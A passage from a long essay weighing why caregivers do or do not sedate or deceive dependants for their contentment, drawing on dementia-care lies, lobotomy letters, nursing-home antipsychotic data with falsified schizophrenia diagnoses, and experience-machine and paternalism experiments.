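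The kind of drug makes a difference. A hidden heart tablet does nothing for the staff except end an argument, whereas a hidden sedative also gives them a quieter corridor. (Much of the quietening in nursing homes involves antipsychotic drugs, whose use depends heavily on legal control.)

*Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* says that there is no clear international guidance on covert medication, and that homes typically write their own policies. Some hospitals follow detailed standards. Hammed, Kinch and Rajamani (2024), in *Monitoring Initiation and Administration of Covert Medication(s) for Service Users*, checked the records of 21 patients on an English dementia ward against ten standards from the Maudsley Prescribing Guidelines, a reference work for psychiatrists. Staff had improved at recording their discussions of covert medication plans since the previous audit. Others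 recommend that nurses consult colleagues and relatives before hiding medication. If staff follow such a procedure, everyone involved except the patient may know about the medication.

### A husband at the cottage

In the same nursing home, a woman whose husband had died several years before got dressed to leave and asked where he was. A staff member told her he was at the cottage with their son. The staff said they felt forced to lie when a resident's family had already hidden the truth.

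Such lies are common in dementia care. *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies* describes a four-year study by Blum of how families deceived relatives with dementia at home. The families withheld information, went along with false beliefs, told white lies and played tricks. Blum concluded that deception was routine and that its main purpose was informal social control, which sounds as if it served the carer's convenience more than the patient's comfort. But Blum relied on carers' own accounts of what they did, which may have been selective.

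Professionals give kinder reasons for lying. Most of the Brazilian speech and language therapists surveyed in *Therapeutic lying* had lied to patients with dementia. They did it to calm an agitated patient or spare her the stress of noticing her memory loss, but also to get her to eat, take her medicine, or stay in the building. They said they considered the patient's best interests. Many of these lies benefit both the patient and the carer. Telling a widow that her husband is at the cottage can spare her from hearing of his death again and save the nurse from having to stop her from leaving.

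Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected deliberate lying with the intention to deceive, but thought a "good lie" or "white lie" acceptable in certain circumstances. Even a good lie seems intended to deceive, so perhaps the participants meant that the lie should be for the patient's sake.

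Fourteen people is a small group, but their opinions matter more than most because whether something counts as wireheading depends on how the person would judge their own life. If a woman whose memory is still fairly good says she would rather hear about the cottage than learn every afternoon that her husband has died, a nurse who later tells her about the cottage is doing what she wanted.

### What relatives wanted from lobotomy

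In a lobotomy, a surgeon cuts connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. Doctors offered the operation and vouched for it, so a family needed neither skill nor secrecy to arrange one. The American psychiatrist Walter Freeman developed a quicker version that he could perform in an office. Tens of thousands of Americans had undergone lobotomies by the late 1950s, according to *The Lobotomy Letters*. In England and Wales, over 10,000 people had the operation between 1942 and 1954, according to *Family influence and psychiatric care*.

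British doctors usually kept lobotomy for patients whom nothing else had helped. *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy* (Hare, 1952) lists the criteria at the Bristol mental hospitals, which included the failure of other treatments and a negligible chance of spontaneous improvement. American families could sometimes get the operation much more easily. In *The Psychologist*, a patient's child recalled that Walter Freeman met her mother on a Friday, declared her schizophrenic and scheduled the operation for straight after the weekend. He didn't ask the patient's husband or mother why they had come to him instead of a psychiatrist. In 1960 he operated on a twelve-year-old boy, Howard Dully, whose father and stepmother had authorised it.

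In *Interpreting lobotomy*, Raz (2014) read the letters that patients and their relatives wrote to Freeman, and found that they often put the ability to work ahead of any change in the illness or in how the patient felt. A husband praised his wife's housework and the lunches she made for the children. A daughter reported that her mother had become "a pretty reliable dishwasher". These families don't seem to have put happiness above everything else. They may have thought that useful work was part of a good life, or they may have needed help with the housework.

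They also wanted to stop seeing the patient suffer. Bert Langer's father wrote that his son had no emotional reaction and so was "spared of any mental torment". The operation had left the son with seizures, and during one he fell against a heating pipe and burned himself severely. He lived in an institution. His parents were still thankful. This is probably the closest case here to wireheading. The father thought his son was better off because he showed no anguish, but the surgery might have removed his ability to show it, along with much else.

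The father was sincere. He and his wife had watched their son suffer and believed the suffering had stopped. After another patient died following a second operation, her sister thanked the surgeons for their concern and said the patient would have thanked them too. Some families agonised over the choice. Science-Based Medicine describes Janet Sternburg's memoir of relatives who decided, with difficulty and on bad information, to have two of her mother's five siblings lobotomised.

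Letters to Freeman are a biased sample, because families who thought he had ruined someone had less reason to keep in touch. Families who had agreed to the operation also had a strong motive to believe it had worked. The official figures aren't much more reliable. *Family influence and psychiatric care* reports that more than 40% of patients in England and Wales recovered or greatly improved, but questions the figure because the study appeared too early to assess long-term effects. It also quotes a warning that probably every patient lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality".

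Some patients asked for treatment themselves. Wilma Rogers, who was 24, had tried numerous drugs and at least six psychiatrists before Freeman operated on her in 1954. He operated again later that year at her request, and she then wrote to ask when she could have the third operation. She killed herself in 1956. Her treatment failed, but nobody was wireheading her, because she had asked for it.

### People who can't object

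Most of the people in these cases can't easily notice what someone is doing to them, or can't do much about it.

| Practice | Could the person notice? | Could the person refuse? | What the carer mostly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opium syrups | No | No | Quiet, often in order to work |
| Sedating medicines for children | Hardly | Seldom | Quiet or sleep |
| Screens | Yes | Yes, but few want to | Calm, or a break |
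| Parents' lies | Often, later on | Not while they believe them | Obedience, sometimes comfort |
| Covert medication | Sometimes | Many already have | Treatment, with less of a struggle |
| Lies in dementia care | Seldom for long | Hardly | Calm, safety and cooperation |
| Lobotomy | Usually | Some asked for it, others had no say | Less suffering and more useful work |

Screens are the clearest exception, since a child knows perfectly well that it is watching a cartoon.

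The capability explanation easily accounts for this pattern. A baby can't taste the difference between medicine and a sedative, call a lawyer, or stop speaking to its mother, while the widower could do something like all three. But the values explanation also fits. Someone has to make decisions for a baby, so a mother who does so isn't overriding a considered choice, whereas the widower can decide for himself whether he wants to be content. The abilities that would help him catch his daughter are largely the same ones that give her a reason to respect his wishes, so it is difficult to tell whether the risk of being caught or respect for his wishes stops her.

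How parents change as their children grow up might help to separate values from lack of means. Setoh and colleagues cite a study in which parents approved less of lying to prevent risky behaviour as children got older, because they wanted to let the children make their own decisions, which is a reason based on values. But older children are also better at spotting lies, and a parent whose lies no longer work might prefer to give autonomy as the reason.

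Covert medication is a better comparison because colleagues and relatives often know about it. A nurse who hides a pill after discussing it with the doctor and the patient's son isn't keeping it secret from anyone likely to punish her. She hides it because the patient has refused it, perhaps several times, so an objection doesn't stop carers who think the person can't judge the matter. This suggests that carers' reluctance to override someone, the *r* in the formula, depends heavily on how competent they think the person is. Covert medication isn't a clean test, though, because discussing it beforehand removes the penalty as well as the secrecy.

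### Calm is cheaper than joy

The carers here wanted a crying baby to sleep or an agitated woman to sit down. Hardly any of them were trying to make someone very happy. Perhaps that's only because their tools were better at producing calm, since chemists don't sell a syrup that makes toddlers very happy.

Parents do deceive their children to make them happy when they have the means. Setoh and colleagues mention parents who tell their children about Santa Claus to make childhood special, although some do it to fit in with the neighbours or to relive their own childhoods. The story costs nothing and works for years, and most parents who tell it presumably think it harmless. It is hard to argue that parents have a general objection to making a child happy with something untrue.

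Carers also want calm for their own sake. Parents give children antihistamines or a phone on long journeys, at bedtime, and while doing chores, when an upset child is the most trouble. If a mother only wanted her son to feel as happy as possible, she would have just as much reason to drug him when he was playing quietly, but the surveys don't describe anybody doing this.

The original puzzle may therefore rest on a mistaken assumption. Both explanations are accounts of what restrains a strong wish to make loved ones happy, but much of what carers do seems to come from a wish to stop distress, especially distress they have to listen to. If the wish for another person's bliss is fairly weak, people don't drug a contented husband into ecstasy partly because they don't particularly want to. In the formula, *a* would be small when *H* means extra joy and large when it means an end to crying.

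### Whose good?

Some carers would say that they were serving the person's real good. *Covert Treatment in Psychiatry* makes this case for hidden medicine. When an acutely psychotic person refuses treatment, relatives may have to choose between hiding the drug, restraining him, and watching him get worse. The paper argues that hiding the drug is the kindest of the three, and that patients often recover enough to accept further treatment and are then grateful.

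Gratitude is tricky evidence, because the widower would also be grateful once the pill had made him content. The psychotic man's gratitude counts for more if he has regained his judgement and now knowingly takes the drug. A carer can test this by telling him what she did and seeing whether he continues the treatment. The test misses patients who never come round, and those who find out and never trust their families again. Relatives' gratitude is weaker evidence. Bert Langer's parents were grateful even though his father's letter described the seizures and the burns.

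Lies to people with dementia divide opinion in the same way. *The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students* reports that some critics regard them as a betrayal of trust or a form of abuse, while people with dementia condone them in certain circumstances. A carer can't find out whether the woman who asked about her husband would forgive the lie by confessing it, because that would mean telling her again that he has died. The carer would have had to ask her years earlier whether she would accept being lied to.

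Nobody can ask a baby's permission, and the child won't be old enough to give an opinion for many years. Most adults who learned that their parents had once given them an antihistamine on a long flight probably wouldn't mind. If Mary Cotton's baby lived to hear about the Godfrey's Cordial, the child might find it harder to accept but could still forgive it, since the family would otherwise not have eaten.

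## How much do detection and punishment hold people back?

In July 2012 the United States government began publishing the share of residents in each nursing home who took antipsychotics. Doctors prescribe these drugs mainly for schizophrenia and similar disorders, but the drugs can also cause drowsiness, so a home can use them to quieten a resident who shouts or wanders. Homes could still get the drugs as easily as before, but inspectors, families and rival homes could now see which homes used them most.

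The change raised the chance of detection, *p* in the formula, but left the drugs as available as before. If fear of exposure restrains people, use should fall when exposure becomes more likely and recover wherever staff find a way to hide it. Staff who already held back for the residents' sake had no reason to change their behavior. Any fall in use is therefore evidence about the people who had been using the drugs and stopped once somebody was looking, not about why everyone else had refrained.

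### A warning with little effect

Antipsychotic use in American nursing homes fell after a 1987 federal law. It rose again in the late 1990s and 2000s as newer drugs that seemed safer replaced the old ones, according to *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes Campaign*. Evidence then accumulated that the newer drugs also raised the risk of death in elderly people with dementia. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put its most serious warning on them, but prescribing changed only a little.

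The values explanation doesn't easily account for this. According to the warning, the drug did more harm than staff had thought, but the warning didn't make staff more likely to be caught using it. Those who cared mainly about the residents' good should have responded strongly. Some of the use may have been justified, since the American Psychiatric Association accepts antipsychotics in dementia when symptoms are severe, dangerous or very distressing to the patient. Some staff, such as night-shift nurses, may also never have read the warning. But these exceptions probably don't account for most of the use.

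Parents may have responded better to reports that opium was harmful, since makers of gripe cordial began advertising that theirs contained no laudanum.

### Once homes had to publish

The share of long-stay nursing home residents taking antipsychotics fell from 23.9% at the end of 2011 to 14.2% in the second quarter of 2025, according to *National Partnership to Improve Dementia Care in Nursing Homes*, published by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees nursing homes. Long-stay residents are those who have stayed more than 100 days. The figure excludes people with schizophrenia, Huntington's disease or Tourette's syndrome, for whom an antipsychotic may be appropriate.

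Alongside the publicity in those years, CMS's campaign trained staff and promoted ways of calming people without drugs, so some nurses may have stopped giving the drugs because they had learned a better method. In 2015 CMS also began counting antipsychotic use towards the one-to-five-star rating that families see when they choose a home. Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Changing the CMS Nursing Home Compare 5-Star Ratings*, followed about a million residents per quarter from 2013 to 2016. Among those with dementia, use was already falling before the ratings changed. It fell further in the first quarter of the new ratings, but only slightly (by 0.48% among Black residents, for example).

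Some nursing homes didn't have to publish their figures on antipsychotic use. Lucas, Bowblis and colleagues (2019), in *Public Reporting of NH Antipsychotic Use*, compared them with homes that did, using resident assessments from 2011 to 2015. Use fell in all the groups they studied. If those groups include the exempt homes, as they seem to, public reporting can't explain the whole decline.

Other countries also reduced use of the drugs. *Trends in Falls and Medicine Use in Australian Long‐Term Care, 2014–2022* cites a steady eight-year decline among older people with dementia in Britain after national guidance in 2006, which by itself would not have exposed anyone. In the Australian homes, use among residents without dementia began falling by 2017, well before a Royal Commission drew public attention to aged care. Doctors there may have come to believe the drugs weren't worth the risk.

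### A diagnosis that hides the drug

Nursing homes report their residents' diagnoses to CMS themselves. A home that wanted a better score could therefore take a resident off the drug, or keep her on it and report that she had schizophrenia. Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood and rarely begins in old age, so a wave of new cases among people in their eighties would be strange.

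The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits CMS's work, looked for such a wave by comparing homes' reports with Medicare records. Its *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) counts residents who were reported to have schizophrenia but had no matching diagnosis in their medical claims for that year or the year before. The number rose from 6,465 in 2015 to 19,009 in 2019. More than three quarters of the 2019 group had a prescription claim for an antipsychotic. One home with the top five-star rating reported 36 residents with schizophrenia, but only three had a claim to support it.

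The timing fits, since drug use began to affect the star ratings in 2015. Lucas and colleagues found that the increase started slightly earlier. Exempting diagnoses didn't increase when publication began in 2012, but from 2014 they rose in the homes that had to publish, especially among residents aged 65 and over. This is better evidence of gaming than the national totals, because a real increase in schizophrenia, or a change in how doctors diagnose it, should also have appeared in homes that didn't have to publish.

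Homes also had the most to gain from relabelling people with dementia as having schizophrenia. *The Relationship Between Dementia, Race, and Schizophrenia Labeling in Nursing Homes* (Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues, 2020) found that reports of schizophrenia rose by 12.3% among residents with dementia between 2011 and 2015, and by 9.3% among the rest. The difference is in the direction we would expect, but fairly small.

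Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, checked a random fifth of Medicare's long-stay residents in 2018 and 2019. Only 54.8% of the schizophrenia diagnoses that homes reported had a matching claim. Certain diagnoses exempt a resident's antipsychotic use from the public figure. Where both the home and the claims showed an antipsychotic, 20.8% of cases had an exempting diagnosis in both sets of records, and another 16.2% had one only in the home's. Homes could therefore exempt 37% of this drug use, and nearly half of those exemptions had no supporting diagnosis in the claims.

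A missing claim doesn't prove that a diagnosis was false. Someone who has had schizophrenia for fifty years may go a year without a doctor billing for it, and Chen and Grabowski warn that records from private Medicare plans are incomplete. The staff's own accounts are stronger evidence. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (March 2026) reviews 40 inspections CMS carried out between 2018 and 2021. At one home, the reported rate of antipsychotic use fell from over 80% to 5% within a few years as staff systematically added schizophrenia to residents' records. A director of nursing at another home said everyone knew that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures."

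Some homes set up electronic alerts for residents who were on antipsychotics but had no schizophrenia diagnosis. At others, staff printed lists of names for the clinicians. One nurse practitioner added schizophrenia to dozens of records in a single day after a phone call. Two homes had instructions from their parent company to diagnose schizophrenia in any resident on antipsychotics who had any of the more than 200 conditions under a "schizophrenia umbrella", including alcoholism, epilepsy and coma.

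The false diagnosis also got past the pharmacist, who has to review each resident's drugs every month and question any that lack a proper reason. A medical director explained that with the right diagnosis, "No one will question the use". When somebody started counting, these people looked for the easiest way to avoid being counted, just as the capability explanation predicts.

HHS OIG chose the 40 inspections partly because they included citations for misuse, so we can't use them to estimate how common misuse was. Connole, writing in the trade press, reported an industry reply that blamed "some bad apples" and pointed out that audits of dementia care or schizophrenia had affected the ratings of fewer than 1% of homes. But that percentage leaves out any home that CMS didn't audit or whose false diagnoses the auditors missed.

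### How much of the fall was real?

False diagnoses can't explain the whole decline. The inspector general's figures (HHS OIG) come from prescription claims and include residents with schizophrenia, so a false diagnosis of schizophrenia doesn't remove a resident from the count.

| What the figure counts | First value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Antipsychotics, from homes' own reports, without exempt residents | 23.9% (end of 2011) | 14.2% (mid-2025) |
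| Antipsychotics, from prescription claims, with exempt residents | 31% (2011) | 22% (2019) |
| Anticonvulsants, from prescription claims | 28% (2011) | 40% (2019) |
| Any drug that affects mood, thinking or behaviour, from prescription claims | about 80% (2011) | about 80% (2019) |

The second row shows a fall of nine percentage points, or 29% of the original level. If monitoring caused the whole fall, and use would otherwise have stayed level, about three in ten of the residents on antipsychotics in 2011 were on them because nobody was monitoring their use. Assuming otherwise level use, that is probably the highest estimate the claims allow, since training and changing medical opinion also contributed to the fall. Use was already declining before the campaign began in 2012, and might have kept declining without it.

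The last two rows are less encouraging. As antipsychotic use fell, homes gave more residents anticonvulsants, which treat epilepsy but can also affect mood and behaviour. The share of residents on at least one drug of this broad kind hardly changed. CMS wasn't counting anticonvulsants, which raises the suspicion that homes swapped a drug that hurt their rating for one that didn't.

That explanation may be only partly right. Doctors also prescribe anticonvulsants for pain, and the inspector general didn't examine medical records to find out why residents were taking them. Prescriptions for mood stabilisers, a group that overlaps with anticonvulsants, were already rising before 2012, although they rose faster afterwards. The 80% figure also includes antidepressants, which many residents presumably need, so the total could stay level for reasons unrelated to keeping people quiet.

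The public figure measures how many residents take antipsychotics, but not how long they take them. Under CMS's guidance, homes should reduce doses gradually and stop the drug as soon as the symptoms that prompted it subside, according to *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration*. A home could reduce its number of users and still keep the remaining ones on antipsychotics for years.

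### What the drugs were for

It matters whether staff gave the drugs to relieve residents' distress or their own. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes’ Inappropriate Use of Antipsychotic Drugs Poses a Risk to Residents* (2026), the companion review of the same 40 inspections, quotes a psychiatrist who told an inspector that the medications were "more [for the] benefit of [the] staff."

A nursing home in Pennsylvania put a woman over 100 on an antipsychotic because she carried dolls and talked happily about her "babies", although the home's psychiatrist admitted that holding a doll was not a delusion. A home in Virginia said it drugged another woman because she shouted at night, which she did when staff were slow to answer her call light. In Louisiana, nurses gave an 88-year-old man an extra dose almost every night without checking whether he needed it, and one of them said they wanted to "keep it smooth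 sailing."

The drug made none of these residents happier, and the woman with the dolls was already happy. The staff drugged residents to make their own work easier, which is exploitation rather than wireheading, even if some staff were fond of them. Such cases show what can happen when detection is weak, but they provide little evidence about how people treat those they love.

The kinder alternative to medication sometimes cost almost nothing. One resident hated the shower nozzle but stayed much calmer when staff poured water over her from a cup. The home gave her antipsychotics and left the cup out of her care plan. A 102-year-old fought the staff who changed her until a nurse found that explaining what was happening calmed her down. But staff have to notice what works and tell the next shift. A director of nursing said medication was "fastest and easiest", and the psychiatrist treating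 another resident said the staff lacked the "man power" to deal with his behaviour.

If lack of time were the main cause, we would expect poorly staffed nursing homes to use far more drugs. HHS OIG found that in 2019, 81% of residents took a psychotropic drug in homes where registered nurses spent 15 minutes or less per resident per day, compared with 75% in homes where they spent more than an hour. The difference is in the expected direction but modest. These figures cover all psychotropic drugs, though, so the difference in sedation may be larger.

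### People who objected

Several people in the inspection reports did object, and some faced consequences for it. An administrator recalled that when the company told staff to add the diagnoses, "We thought it was wrong". Staff at one home said that their director of nursing refused to sign residents' assessments until they had added schizophrenia, even if they strongly opposed it. Punishment worked against people's scruples here, because the threat of a low CMS rating led the company to pressure the director, who then pressured nurses who would otherwise have told the truth.

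These nurses objected to falsifying a record and may have minded the drugs less. Some clinicians objected to both. A psychiatrist wrote of one resident that "She does not need this medication" and asked for a non-drug approach. Another resident's attending physician added schizophrenia to the resident's file several times, while his psychiatrist kept recording that he didn't have it. The psychiatrist had nothing obvious to gain from this, and it wasn't helping the facility's rating, so it looks like concern for the patient or for the truth.

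A nurse with these values may still give the drug, because the decision isn't hers. So we can't infer from the number of residents on antipsychotics how many of the staff would have given them if the choice had been theirs.

### The count in 2026

CMS has since made false diagnoses less useful. From 28 January 2026, under CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), it checks homes' reports against Medicare and Medicaid claims. This catches drugs that homes fail to report as well as diagnoses that no claim supports. Unreported use was not trivial, since HHS OIG's *CMS Could Improve the Data It Uses to Monitor Antipsychotic Drugs* had identified 12,091 residents in 2018 with a claim for an antipsychotic that their homes hadn't reported. (Some of these gaps are innocent. Homes report only on the seven days before an assessment and can miss a drug that a resident took the week before.)

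The national rate was 14.64% on the old measure and 16.98% on the new one, so the old measure missed about one in seven of the residents the new one counts. Even the higher rate is well below the 23.9% of 2011, although CMS would probably have found more users that year too if it had checked the claims.

The stricter measure also counted some residents who should have been excluded. CMS discovered that some of them had a history of schizophrenia and planned to correct the figures in April 2026, according to a trade association's notice, WHCA's *CMS Updates Long Stay Antipsychotic Measure Calculation*. AHCA/NCAL's *Hospice Exclusion Correction Announced for the Long-Stay Antipsychotic Measure* reports that the measure also wrongly included some hospice patients, about 2% of its residents for the first quarter, with a correction due on 28 October.

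AARP's *Nursing Home Quality and Safety Dashboard* (2026) reports a latest national figure of about 15%. The drop from 16.98% may not be a further improvement, because CMS changed the calculation in between. State figures range from 8% in Washington, D.C. to 25% in South Dakota. National rules can't explain this gap, because homes in both places have the same drugs and are subject to the same federal rating. It might be due to residents' needs, local medical habits or how strict state inspectors are.

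Penalties remain moderate. In 2018 and 2019, CMS issued about 3,000 citations a year for unnecessary use of psychotropic drugs, among nearly 16,000 nursing homes. The HHS inspector general wants heavier fines for false diagnoses, published audit results and better information for families. CMS neither accepted nor rejected these proposals, and the inspector general still lists all three as unimplemented.

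### Nurses and daughters

Detection clearly changed what nursing homes did, but a nurse isn't in the same position as Ruth or Clare. Nursing staff turnover averages 46% a year, according to AARP, so a nurse may have known a resident for only a few months. She looks after many people, and a resident who shouts keeps the others awake. Even if she cares about him, she knows less about him than a daughter who remembers what he was like at fifty.

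The penalties differ too. CMS can fine a nursing home and lower its star rating, and both affect the nurse through her employer. Ruth has no employer, so she would answer only to her father, and only if he found out. Nobody reviews the medicines in a private house each month or checks them against a list of diagnoses.

If detection were the main restraint on both relatives and nurses, we might therefore expect relatives at home to sedate people more than nurses do. The nursing-home figures can't settle this, because they come from forms that institutions have to file and families don't. A comparison would also have to allow for need, since a daughter whose father wanders every night has the same reasons as a nurse for wanting him quiet, and she also gets less sleep.

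The inspection reports mention relatives mostly as people from whom the homes had withheld information. One relative had gone with a resident to all his appointments at the veterans' hospital but learned of his supposed schizoaffective disorder only from the inspectors. Homes used that diagnosis in the same way as schizophrenia. A court-appointed guardian who was due to report to a judge the following month hadn't known about her ward's diagnosis. HHS OIG recommends telling families more, partly because informed relatives can help guard against misuse.

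Their anger suggests that they cared about more than having a quiet parent. But they were reacting to a false diagnosis and to somebody else's secrecy, and they weren't the ones answering the call light at night. The recommendation also assumes that relatives will be on the resident's side, which is reasonable when a stranger gives the drug. But if a daughter is giving it to her father, the person most likely to notice is no longer looking out for him.

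## What do people choose for others when they can choose freely?

A daughter who has the pill might not use it because she doubts that it works or fears being caught. Researchers can remove both worries by asking people about an imaginary machine that always works, or by letting them make a small decision for a stranger who will never know who made it. If people still hold back, their restraint needs another explanation.

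In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), the philosopher Dan Weijers reports an August 2012 survey in which first-year philosophy and marketing students each read one of seven stories and ticked one of two answers. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's own version of the experience machine story, only 13 (about 16%) chose the machine.

Another of the stories is about a stranger called Boris. He has just discovered that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now settle in one or the other for good, and he won't remember having chosen. The question is what is "the best thing for Boris to do for himself", ignoring any effect on his family, his friends or society.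 Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, quotes the story in full and gives the result: 54.5% of the students said Boris should choose the machine. (Rowland puts the number of students at 82, but no whole number out of 82 comes to 54.5%. Weijers's notes give 77, and 42 out of 77 does.)

This question removes everything on the right-hand side of the formula, because the students didn't have to worry about cost, detection or Boris's anger. They only had to say whether the extra happiness outweighed whatever he would lose by living in a machine, and slightly more than half thought it did. If a student thought the same about their own father, concern for his real good wouldn't stop them from plugging him in. Something else would have to stop them, such as respect for his wishes or the lack of a machine.

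### Twelve points or eighteen?

We can't attribute the whole difference between 16% and 55% to choosing for someone else, because the story about Boris differs from Nozick's in several ways. Weijers therefore wrote intermediate versions. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), the slides for a talk, divides a difference of 40 percentage points into three steps. Removing distractions from Nozick's story, while still asking students about their own lives, added 16 points to the share choosing the machine. Asking about a stranger instead added 12, and saying that the stranger had already spent half his life in a machine added another 12.

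The paper's figures for the step from oneself to a stranger seem inconsistent. The reported p-value of 0.015 means that if students judged both cases alike, a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, would occur by chance only 1.5% of the time. But with about 80 students reading each version, a 12-point gap would occur more often than that. A p-value of 0.015 would require a gap of roughly 18 points.

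Both figures are probably right, because Weijers ran the survey twice. In 2011, 60% of students chose the machine for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, and 48% for a stranger who hadn't. This 12-point difference matches the other 12-point gap in the slides, so the slides seem to describe the 2011 students and the paper those of 2012, although the two give different p-values for the 2011 difference. If the slides do describe 2011, the gap between choosing for oneself and for a stranger was 12 points that year and somewhat larger in 2012.

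Weijers used a stranger to reduce status quo bias, an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. On this view, people judge more clearly when the life isn't their own. But they may also just demand less on a stranger's behalf. I might want my own friendships to be real but not care much whether a stranger's are. A daughter choosing for her father is somewhere between choosing for herself and choosing for a stranger, and we can't tell which she is closer to from the size of the gap between people's choices in those two cases.

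### Boris makes up his own mind

The students judged which decision would be better for Boris, but Boris makes the decision himself, so none of them had to put anyone into a machine. Weijers also wrote versions about a cousin and a friend, and the friend version includes the words "you would never actually tell him your opinion". A student could think the machine best for Boris and still be horrified if somebody put him into it while he was asleep.

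The surveys are therefore evidence about concern for real good (*b* and *D* in the formula), but not about *r*, the reluctance to override someone's will. They don't show that half of us would wirehead a stranger, let alone a parent.

Responses to Nozick's machine are also imperfect evidence about real good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that about a third of the students who rejected the machine gave reasons that the story had ruled out, such as that it might break down or fail to deliver the promised bliss. Those students were objecting to the means, and some of them might plug in if they were convinced that the machine worked.

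The same article describes a study by Hindriks and Douven (2018) that replaced the machine with a pill. The share of people favouring pleasure rose from 29% to 53%. The pill makes people feel much better but leaves them in the real world with the people they know. The daughter's pill would do much the same, since her father would still see the empty chair across the table. He would lose a feeling that fits his situation, and about half of the people in the study seem to have thought that an acceptable loss. But agreeing to take such a pill knowingly is very different from drinking it unawares.

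### Two equally happy lives

Rowland thought Weijers had shown less about hedonism than he claimed. In the original story, the machine offers Boris a far more enjoyable life, so someone could believe that contact with reality is good for him and still tell him to choose the machine because the extra pleasure is worth more. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives were equally long and happy and the machine never malfunctioned. He gave it to 81 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

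Seventy-three participants, about 90%, said Boris should choose the real life. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven wrote explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or believed, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants had no option to answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Rowland had partly dealt with this by asking people to explain their choices. Only one of the 73 said it made no difference, and most wrote that reality mattered in itself. A larger problem is that Boris loses no pleasure by choosing reality. Someone who is 95% sure that only pleasure counts should still advise him to take the real life, just in case. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but the weight could be tiny.

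A caregiver never faces Rowland's question, because nobody would drug a father to make him no happier. She has to decide how much happiness would make up for the loss. An earlier experiment by De Brigard (2010) is more relevant to that decision, although only 24 people answered each version. He asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. If real life would be a maximum-security prison, 87% preferred to stay, according to Rowland, but only 50% did if it would be a millionaire's life in Monaco. Most people apparently accept unreality more readily when the alternative is misery. The widower is miserable, so a caregiver's concern for his real good may not protect him.

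People might be more willing to enter a machine if they would otherwise be alone. In 2018 Weijers asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 people that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of them said yes. Weijers concludes in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) that other people matter more to us than reality does. That seems mostly fair, though nearly a third of the second group would have stayed outside without their friends and family.

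People in the first group who had felt more depressed during the previous week were also more likely to accept. Weijers warned that he had tested many possible predictors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the second group showed no sign of the same pattern. Still, people may find it easiest to believe that a machine or a pill would be best for someone else when that person is lonely and depressed, though a daughter who calls her lonely father every evening would know that he hasn't lost everyone.

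### Four dollars for certain

Weijers's students made a hypothetical choice, but Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, gave 8,004 Americans a decision that could affect a real person's pay.

They first offered online workers a bonus of either $4 for certain or a lottery with an even chance of $10 or nothing. The workers said which they would prefer when the odds were plain, and again when the odds were confusing. In one of the confusing versions, a worker learned that 1% of lottery tickets win and that his ticket had passed a test that is right 99% of the time. Such a ticket wins half the time, though it is easy to think it is almost certain to win. Out of 10,000 tickets, 100 win and the test passes 99 of them, while 9,900 lose and the test wrongly passes 99 of those. Other workers received a wrong figure for the odds.

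The researchers kept only the workers who wanted the lottery when they were confused and the $4 when they weren't. They then described one such worker to each of the 8,004 Americans, whom they called spectators. A spectator knew that the worker was mistaken about the odds and would want the $4 if he understood them. Half the spectators could take away the worker's choice and give him the $4, and the other half could tell him the true odds before he chose. Spectators in both groups could also leave him alone. The researchers carried out one decision in five, and the worker never learned that a spectator had been involved.

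About 87% of spectators gave the worker the true odds when they could, but only 32% took away his choice. A worker who knew the true odds would choose the $4 anyway, so both ways of helping him should lead to the same payment, and a spectator who cared only about the worker's outcome would be equally willing to use either. The results were similar whether the worker had miscalculated or received a wrong figure, and Republicans decided much as everyone else did.

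The capability explanation doesn't easily account for this. Restricting the choice took one click, carried no penalty and was just as likely to take effect as giving information. Unlike the trick-or-treaters, who could pocket sweets, the spectators had nothing to gain for themselves by behaving badly. Yet about two-thirds of them wouldn't override a stranger's choice, even to give him what he would have chosen with better information. Slipping a father a pill he would refuse is considerably more intrusive than restricting a stranger's choice in this way.

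### Harm or refusal?

Some of the spectators who left the worker's choice alone may have done so because they thought the lottery, which pays $5 on average, was better for him. Bartling and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 6,033 new spectators and added a third group, who had to choose either the $4 or the lottery for the worker. In this group, 69.8% chose the $4. In the other two groups, 35.4% took away the choice and 82.5% gave information, similar to the first study.

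If about 70% think the $4 is better for the worker but only 35% will impose it on him, roughly 34% must think it better and still refuse to impose it. Bartling and colleagues call these people libertarian paternalists, who will help someone get what he wants but won't take away his freedom to choose. Welfarists care only about how well off he ends up, and will override his choice if they think doing so will make him better off. The researchers worked out how large each group was by comparing the three sets of answers.

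| Kind of spectator | Thinks the $4 is better for the worker | Takes away his choice | Tells him the odds | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfarist who agrees with the worker's informed preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | 35.4% |
| Libertarian paternalist | Yes | No | Yes | 34.4% |
| Welfarist who thinks the lottery is better for him | No | No | No | 17.5% |
| Neither type | No | No | Yes | 12.7% |

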